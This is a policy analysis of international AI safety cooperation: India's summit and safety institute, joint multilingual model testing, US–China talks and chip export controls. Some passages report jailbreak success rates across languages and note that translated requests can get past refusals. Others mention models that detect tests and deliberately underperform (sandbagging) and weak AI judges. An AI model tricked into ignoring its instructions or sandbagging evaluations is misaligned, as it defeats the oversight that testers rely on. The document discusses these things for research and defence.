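Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", TIME reported. Still, the Indian negotiators deserve some credit for finding words that everyone could accept. The Paris statement of 2025 was not binding either, yet the Americans and British refused to sign it.

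Thirteen AI developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve their tests in languages and cultural settings that developers have neglected. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language promise the first of its kind, though it is not binding.

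The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 of the signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and four Indian developers. None of the 11 is Chinese. Ravindran said two companies declined to sign but did not name them.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 could make a company hold back a dangerous model, but neither of the New Delhi promises would. The New Delhi commitments leave the earlier ones in place but don't strengthen them.

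### Did the summit neglect safety?

Before India's summit began, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that he feared its broad agenda would dilute what Britain had started at Bletchley. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School doubted that an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far behind it in AI. She had co-written a proposal for separate tracks, in which a small group of leading countries and companies would work on advanced AI and a larger group would work on using AI for the public good.

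Abhishek Singh answered that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He acknowledged risks, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but added that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

That is weak evidence of safety, because the critics were mainly worried about models that did not exist yet. Anthropic's Mythos appeared two months later. In June, Ravindran said that people had not expected models to find and exploit software weaknesses on their own, and that he was even more worried about open-weight models with significant abilities.

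Ravindran defended the summit's priorities by arguing that developing countries could use AI to improve basic health care, education and government services. He therefore thought it wrong to begin by telling them about "a 0.0001 percent existential risk".

His argument depends heavily on that number, which he probably did not mean as a serious estimate. One chance in a million of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and better health care could easily save more lives than that. If the chance were 1%, the average would be 80 million deaths, and leaving the subject for later would be much harder to justify.

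Before the summit, the safety researcher Stuart Russell and staff from Britain's institute met the Indian officials Abhishek Singh and Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, at a closed event in New Delhi that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped organise. During the summit, ministers and safety experts discussed how developing countries could shape safety standards together, according to NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), an Indian government account.

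The International AI Safety Report got less attention. Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio was due to speak about it at the Canadian embassy, but traffic delayed him and he had to appear by video link. He did not appear on the summit's main stage, according to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*.

### Computing power, languages and existing harms

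Indian officials think countries need access to AI to take part in safety talks. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can participate meaningfully (Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). He is partly right, because a country without skilled testers and enough chips can't check what other countries tell it, though it can still discuss risks without building models.

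Restricted access can also be a safety problem. If a developer lets only selected customers use a model that finds software flaws, an Indian bank may be unable to use it to repair its systems, and attackers may then get an open-weight model with similar skills. Ravindran said India would have to rely on foreign models for this work because it was unclear whether Indian ones were good enough.

The government is trying to reduce this dependence. It announced in January 2025 that more than 18,000 AI chips were available to Indian users, and at the summit it set a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The Indian conglomerate Reliance said it would invest $110 billion in AI infrastructure over seven years, and the Tata Group agreed to build data centres with OpenAI, according to ISAS (2026), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore. In November 2026 an Indian company launched the Chariot-1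 models with support from the IndiaAI Mission (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

Many Indian researchers also define safety more broadly, to include harm that AI is already causing. Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, said in Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality* that most Western models have little understanding of caste. A model that passed an American test for racial bias might still reject job applicants whose surnames suggest a low caste. Ravindran would also count jobs lost to systems that are not ready to work alone, and people's emotional dependence on chatbots, as harms.

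Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings and images) are another priority. In October 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI rules covering deepfakes, AI safety and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

Amnesty International was disappointed by the summit's treatment of existing harms. It said the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop destructive uses of AI by governments and companies, and pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions (JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026)). This criticism is harder for the organisers to dismiss than Miailhe's, because they could tell Miailhe that they had different priorities, while Amnesty was objecting to how little they had done about their own.

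### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025. It is a network in which the IndiaAI Mission runs a central hub and universities, companies and other partners take on research projects (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025). The institute's mandate includes designing approaches to safety that suit the developing world.

A network lets the government use experts who already have jobs and equipment elsewhere. But no single team is responsible for testing a new frontier model in the weeks before its release. A developer might also hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen institutions, any of which could leak it.

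The IndiaAI Mission supports 13 safety projects. According to the Atlantic Council, researchers at IIT Jodhpur are using one to work on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of harmful or incorrect data from a trained model without retraining it. This could complement the London scientists' proposal to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, because developers sometimes discover such knowledge only after training.

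AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* reports that the government chose five of the projects from more than 400 proposals. Three are for detecting deepfakes, one is for finding gender bias in AI used in farming, and one is for finding security weaknesses in language models. These are useful subjects, but only the security project is close to the work of the British and American institutes.

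The institute has a low profile even in India. The Atlantic Council noticed before the summit that the institute was missing from the agenda. Twenty months after Vaishnaw's announcement, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). India was also not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, so its researchers have had less contact with foreign testers than Japanese researchers have.

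### Talks with the United States

India and the United States talk about AI mostly as a matter of trade and technology. In February 2025 Trump and Modi agreed on a technology partnership that included plans for AI infrastructure. Six months later the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. India also belongs to the Quad, a group with Australia, Japan and the United States that works partly on technology. It was due to host a Quad summit in 2025, but the leaders did not meet that year.

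India's relations with the United States improved in February 2026, when the two governments announced a trade deal. During the AI summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips and AI, whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) treats India's joining as a sign of warmer relations.

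The Trump administration mainly wants India to buy American AI. Kratsios told the summit that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology". BOOM took him to mean American technology, which seems a fair reading. It is unclear whether the two countries' safety institutes also work together on testing.

### China and BRICS

In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on the disputed Himalayan border, killing at least 24 people. India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps as threats to its security. Given this distrust of Chinese software, India will probably be slow to share information with China about weaknesses in its own AI systems. Relations have improved since the two countries agreed on border patrols in October 2024, and Modi visited China in 2025.

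TIME reported that China, which it calls India's strategic adversary, was "all but absent" from the summit in New Delhi. But the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, so China's poor attendance may have had little to do with the two countries' border dispute.

India and China discuss AI in BRICS, a group of large developing countries that also includes Brazil, Russia and South Africa. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI in July 2025, before India took over as chair. They wanted global rules that would reduce risks, respect sovereignty, meet the needs of developing countries and operate under the UN Charter (BRICS).

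Under India's chairmanship, BRICS continued to emphasize development. At their May 2026 meeting in New Delhi, foreign ministers called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible (The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026)). In a joint statement on AI and sustainable development, the members' science academies complained that a few countries and firms held most AI capability (INSA's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026)).

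Xi went to New Delhi for the BRICS summit in September, two weeks before he visited Washington. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a Xinhua report, says the leaders' declaration describes AI as an immense opportunity for growth. The report mentions no AI risks. In Washington, Xi's government agreed to an incident channel. Chinese officials evidently discuss the dangers of frontier AI with the Americans and its benefits with developing countries.

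With Xi in the audience, Modi warned in his speech against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash (2026), in *BRICS Summit 2026*). The phrase could apply to American limits on chip exports or Chinese limits on rare earths, and Modi seems to have left open which he meant.

### What can India change?

India has already widened the agenda, though this has not yet made any frontier model safer. Nearly 90 countries endorsed a declaration about access, skills and local use of AI, and Switzerland must decide how much of this to keep for the 2027 summit. Some safety specialists welcomed the change. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the field had done a poor job of including developing countries. Researchers from several of those countries used India's summit to launch a network on trustworthy AI, described in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*.

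India's record as a convener is mixed. The United States and China both signed the text of its AI summit in February, but few Chinese officials attended. Xi came to India in September for the BRICS summit, but the United States is not a BRICS member. There is no sign that American and Chinese officials used either event to negotiate about AI risks. India may still be useful for larger meetings, since it is on reasonable terms with both governments and neither can easily accuse it of representing the other.

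India could probably do most for AI safety by testing models in many languages. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English but only 90% in Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of Indians speak. It would be ten times as likely to answer a dangerous request in Bhojpuri. Attackers anywhere in the world could translate their requests into Bhojpuri, so the weakness would also put people outside India at risk.

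So far India has supplied few such tests. In Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (October 2026), Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In the same article, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, called for wider consultation on safety rules. India would have a stronger claim to a place in AI safety talks if it brought test results that the Americans and Chinese did not have.

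Ravindran thinks that India should try to join the United States and China in building frontier models, and that until then it can bargain with access to its large market. The government could use this leverage to promote safety by refusing to buy a model until its developer had published safety tests in the main Indian languages. American and Chinese companies would then have the same commercial reason to run the tests, even if their governments had stopped talking.

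## Which safety work can rivals share?

Rival countries can share definitions, general testing methods and ways to check each other's claims without giving much away. They will find it harder to share test questions about biological weapons or access to unreleased models, because these could help the other side build something dangerous.

Safety work often has harmful uses too. For example, a test of whether a model could help a terrorist grow a virus needs questions about the steps that beginners get wrong. A hostile reader could use those questions as a list of things to learn, and a developer who wanted a more dangerous model could use the test to measure progress.

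A method that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. For example, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. The same training makes the model better at following instructions, so a country that taught a rival to do it well would also improve the rival's products.

Even advice on testing AI models can help a rival improve its own. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers need elicitation techniques like this to see what a model can do at its best, but the techniques work just as well for someone who only wants a better model.

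The table below puts six kinds of safety work in rough order, starting with the one that helps a rival least.

| Safety work | What a rival could gain | What countries could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Almost nothing | Complete definitions |
| Incident statistics | Hints about where systems fail | Totals by type and severity |
| Evaluation methods | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability | Scoring rules and known errors |
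| Test questions | A guide to a dangerous task, or a way to train a model to pass | Questions on harmless subjects |
| Safeguards | More usable models, and clues for getting round the other side's safeguards | General designs and failure rates |
| Model access | A chance to copy abilities or tamper with the system | Supervised tests of released models |

Which safety work is easiest for rivals to share depends on the details. A test question about racial bias gives a rival less sensitive information than a full account of how an agent escaped from a laboratory.

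### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and 21 co-authors work at Western universities and research organisations, so their paper mostly reflects what Western governments might worry about. It considers four ways in which joint safety research could go wrong:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power network.
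- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then assess four areas of research for these risks and conclude that it is easier to cooperate on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification methods test a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model, and usually reveal nothing about how to build a better one. The paper compares verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a rival that helped design a method could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the methods in public and paying people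 to find flaws.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. Both sides already know most of what they contain, so neither learns much that it could use against the other. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers and software bought for safety research can also do other work. The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Two countries could compare tests for false or biased answers quite freely, but a test of hacking ability may contain secrets, and a joint test may give foreign researchers privileged access to the model.

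This verdict is plausible, but verification is safe to share partly because the field is so young. The paper describes methods for verifying the use of computing power as at an early stage, and mathematical proofs of safety as inadequate for language models. Rivals would therefore have little to steal from each other, but they also couldn't use much of the work soon. The paper doesn't compare the benefits of work in each area, so a government can't use it alone to decide where to start.

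Sharing a finished safeguard has a good precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safeguards are often harder to separate from the rest of the system, because developers train many of them into the model.

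Academics already share a good deal of safety work without an agreement between governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and has stayed ahead since.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has brought Chinese and Western researchers together to decide what to study. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended a meeting on 26 April 2025 that led to a paper on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups safety research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release.

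A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. In the resulting text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the contributors added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their most urgent priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested;
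- protection against the misuse of open-weight models, which they estimate are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones;
- ways to check AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems.

The contributors came from many of the organisations that would have to do this work. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, an official from India's technology ministry and a member of Japan's institute. Their listed affiliations include a research academy under China's industry ministry but no American government body.

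The 2026 text borrows the idea of "areas of mutual interest" from Bucknall's paper, meaning research that competitors can share without giving up much. It applies the idea more broadly, counting better tests for dangerous abilities as a shared global interest, whereas Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as one of the harder areas for cooperation. Yoshua Bengio helped write both texts. They don't quite contradict each other, because countries can all want better tests and still be afraid to exchange them.

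Bengio and colleagues compare sharing AI safety research to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety. The comparison works well for ordinary accidents, which damage confidence in the whole industry. It works less well for biological misuse, because research on that risk could help someone make a weapon, which a crash report usually wouldn't.

### A network without China

Government testers in ten places already work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024. After a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

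The members met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

American officials partly see the network as a way to spread their own approach. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American testing centre CAISI, said in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". China is therefore unlikely to join soon, even if it wants to.

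But Chinese testers can use what the network publishes. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers tests marked by computer. It recommends marking every model's answers by the same rules but sometimes varying the instructions between models, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less able than it is. It also recommends keeping questions or answers private, since a model that has seen them in training may score too well.

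The guidance includes advice on elicitation, so the members evidently think general advice of this kind is safe to publish. Canada's institute wants testers to explain their aims and methods as openly as possible but withhold biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber test data.

### What went wrong in the joint tests

The network has also run three joint tests, which show how hard it is to get comparable results even among friendly countries. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024, as a proof of concept using an open model, Llama 3.1 405B. According to a summary by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the questions came from standard tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. The questions revealed nothing dangerous, but the exercise showed that the institutes needed to align their methods.

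All the members except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which tested whether Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would refuse harmful requests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested AI agents. Singapore ran most of the tests on refusals, fraud and data leaks, and people at the other institutes judged the answers in their assigned languages.

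| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | Harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model | Fraud and leaks of private information by agents |
| Languages | Ten, including Mandarin, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili | Nine, including Mandarin, Japanese, Telugu and Hindi |
| Material | Over 6,000 translated prompts | About 1,200 translated tasks |
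| Average pass rate, better model | 85.1% | About 46% |
| Average pass rate, worse model | 73.7% | About 23% |

The two exercises used different tasks, so the lower rates don't prove that agents are less safe than chatbots. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task, which isn't dangerous.

Translation caused some of the errors. In the second exercise, the Malay translation turned a request to "forge" handwriting into a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. In the third, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software the agent had to use, so the software failed.

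Differences in law and judgement caused others. Canadian researchers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers under Canadian law. One prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. In another case, the models gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The French judge thought the answer was detailed enough to help someone do it, but the English judge didn't.

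Still, Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers. One of the largest differences appeared in Japan's run, where attempts to trick one model into ignoring its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Using an AI model to judge the answers was cheaper than using people but not reliable enough to replace them. In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. In the third, disagreement reached 41% for one combination of judge and language. AI judges often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice.

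Britain, Australia and the EU also tested two models on hacking puzzles. Seah and colleagues report that the choice of puzzle collection affected the results more than any setting the testers changed. In the easier collection, a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because it gave the wrong name for a file.

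Such faults would be a serious problem between rivals because they make a model look less capable than it is. If China reported a surprisingly low score for a Chinese model, American officials might suspect a lie when the real cause was a mislabelled file. They would need the testers' records to tell the difference.

A country can also take part in a joint test without being able to check it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya judged the Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. China would probably reject such a role, given Cai Cuihong's view that it could not accept American test results as an international standard.

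### Testing both countries' models from Beijing

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that briefed OpenAI's staff in October 2026, avoids some of these problems by monitoring Chinese and Western models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced the platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025, and described the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

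The platform tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI built it because developers don't follow a common standard when they assess their own models, and one-off tests by outsiders don't show whether risks are rising.

A single team can apply the same questions and marking rules to models from both countries without either government handing over secrets. But outsiders usually can't test models that companies haven't released. American officials may also distrust results from Beijing. An American group could reduce that problem by testing the same models and comparing its results with Concordia AI's.

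### Comparing results without exchanging questions

Suppose the American and Chinese governments want to compare how well their models answer questions about making biological weapons. Each has 200 questions that it won't show the other. They agree on the subjects, the marking rules and the number of attempts. Each then tests the same two open-weight models and its own country's best closed model. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means more dangerous knowledge.

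| Model | American test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| Open model 1 | 40% | 50% |
| Open model 2 | 60% | 70% |
| American closed model | 75% | Not tested |
| Chinese closed model | Not tested | 75% |

Both open models scored ten points higher on the Chinese test than on the American one, so the Chinese test is probably easier. The Chinese closed model would score about 65% on the American test, so the two closed models are probably not equally dangerous, although they seem so at first.

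With 200 questions, chance could easily move a score of 75% by six points in either direction, so the gap between the closed models could partly be luck. More questions and more open models would make the result more reliable.

This exchange gives the governments fairly good evidence that their tests measure something similar, because both tests put the open models in the same order and the same distance apart. If the Chinese test had reversed the order, the testers would have known to look for a translation error, a faulty marking rule or a real difference between the questions.

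However, the exchange can't prove that either government told the truth about its closed model. A government could test a weaker version, leave out the best elicitation techniques or report a lower number. Testing the open models wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only how difficult each test is. Even an honest tester could get a low score if the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

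A high score also wouldn't prove that a beginner could make a weapon, since answering questions is easier than laboratory work. Researchers test for this by comparing how well people do a related but harmless task with and without the model's help. The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes such studies among its priorities.

The governments would learn more if each could test the other's models with its secret questions. The Americans can already do this with Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese testers trying a closed American model have to send their questions to the company's servers, where its staff might read them.

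Bengio and colleagues describe a possible solution, a "double-blind" system in which the testers can't see the model's parameters and the developer can't see the questions. They say secure methods are possible, but engineers still have to build efficient systems and decide how much access each test needs. Chinese testers would also need proof that the model inside the system was the one the American company used. The two countries could work on this verification problem together.

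## How does competition limit the talks?

Competition has narrowed the US–China talks without stopping them. In 2026 the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel while the United States was tightening its export controls, which are legal limits on selling or providing goods, software or services abroad. The US government kept those controls off the agenda. The rivalry also makes it harder for the two countries to test each other's models and for their experts to meet.

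### Chips and rented computing power

Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. The best chip Chinese companies can currently buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, according to the November interview with Bessent that AsiaOne reported. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, and a month later the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)).

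Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent said this was because China is trying to build its own chips. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases from Nvidia. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, made specially for the Chinese market.

Until November 2026, American rules let Chinese companies get around the limits by renting top Nvidia chips by the hour in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, which took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

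Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. That is enough to run experiments or adapt an existing model, but frontier developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule therefore mainly affects frontier AI, which is also the subject of the talks.

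The rule counts linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work across connected sites. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Chinese negotiators could not raise any of this in the September talks on AI. Stanciuc reported that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Greer does not seem to have given a reason. The Americans probably remembered China's complaints in Geneva about the controls, and they knew that Congress would attack any concession.

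Excluding chips from the talks made it easier to agree on an incident channel, because the two sides didn't have to settle their biggest technology dispute first. But it also left the Americans with little to offer in return for anything more demanding, such as independent tests of Chinese models before release.

The US Treasury and the National Security Council helped write the November rule, according to the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks, so Chinese officials can't dismiss the rule as the work of another part of the government.

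### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. US officials also suspect that Alice Huang is a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang later that month.

The affair seems to have had little direct effect on the talks. American officials said before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump did not plan to mention it to Xi, and Bessent said afterwards that it had not come up. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, predicted that the scandal would "be in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

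The scandal probably didn't cause the November rule either. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as nearly complete. The scandal may have hastened it, because Huang had been the industry's best-known critic of chip controls and the Commerce Department was under pressure to look tougher.

Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of restricting exports to Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). If so, diplomacy limited competition in this case. Trump may only have been defending a colleague, but his remark will make such delays riskier for officials.

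Congress is already investigating. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). That date is within days of Trump's planned meeting with Xi in Miami.

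Senators from both parties were hostile to chip sales to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Both statements are in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). A president could still loosen the controls, but would have trouble presenting that as a safety measure.

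### Access to American models

In June 2026 the United States briefly applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos and Fable. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

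According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department imposed the controls after an American company reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. The department cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would benefit. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the limits on Mythos, and four days later it withdrew the order entirely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

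The order probably changed little for people in China, where Anthropic did not offer its models anyway. It was a bigger shock for friendly countries. On its face, it treated British and Japanese government testers the same as Chinese ones, although American developers rely on foreign institutes to help find dangerous abilities in their models.

It also left a legal problem for joint testing. The law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a question to its American model and gets an answer, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The Commerce Department had said for years that using software remotely was not an export, but its June order assumed that it was.

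If the June interpretation is right, an American company might need a licence to let a Chinese scientist test a model under supervision, or even to use the model to answer the scientist's questions during a meeting. The department has withdrawn the order, but a cautious company lawyer would still take it into account. The November rule, by contrast, formally removed a related control on model weights that the Biden administration had created.

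### Accusations of distillation

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of the strong model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic argued that distilled models might lack the original's safeguards, so the dispute is partly about safety.

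These accusations are plausible, but they come from competitors who hold most of the evidence. Breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime. The Chinese government rejects the broader charge that its companies owe their success to theft. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that when the United States imposed sanctions in October over the alleged theft of trade secrets, a commerce ministry spokesperson credited Chinese progress to long-term research and investment. The report does not say whether those sanctions concerned distillation.

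Distillation makes joint safety testing harder because both involve sending a model many questions and keeping the answers. If Chinese researchers asked an American model 1,000 questions 20 times each, they would collect 20,000 answers, which a suspicious company could see as free training data.

The difference in scale should help, since those 20,000 answers are about 0.125% of the exchanges that Anthropic complained about. A company could allow a test of this size through one named account, stop it at an agreed number of answers and let the testers keep only the scores. It would lose very little, even if the testers were dishonest. But the companies have to want to do this, and accusing Chinese laboratories of fraud makes it awkward to invite them in.

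### Trading chips for safety

One proposed solution is to trade "chips for safety": the United States would loosen its chip controls, and China would promise stronger safety measures. The proposal is attractive because the controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to discuss. The United States already gives up some control over chips in return for money, so it could in principle do the same in return for safety.

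Scott Singer, who studies AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that the United States should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. He considers a grand bargain to end the AI rivalry neither realistic nor desirable. He prefers a narrow conversation about extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them.

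Singer is optimistic about a narrow conversation mainly because China now takes these risks more seriously. He cites Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, whose results resembled Anthropic's, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. China's greater concern also weakens the case for the United States to trade chips for better Chinese tests. If there is a 70% chance that China would adopt such tests for its own protection, giving up chips could raise that chance by at most 30 percentage points.

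Offering China chips in exchange for safety measures could even backfire, because Chinese officials would have a reason to hold back measures they would have taken anyway and to present each one as a concession.

Timing is another difficulty. If China received 100,000 advanced chips in March and stopped its safety tests in June, the United States could refuse to sell more, but it couldn't take back the ones it had delivered. It would also need a way to know that the tests had stopped.

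Renting out computing power would avoid part of this problem, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. The United States could license the rental of chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company for three months at a time, and renew the licence only if inspectors confirmed that the company was testing its models. The November rule already creates the necessary licences, although its purpose is to keep Chinese companies out. This seems better than selling chips, but it would still help Chinese companies build more capable models, and Congress would probably oppose it strongly.

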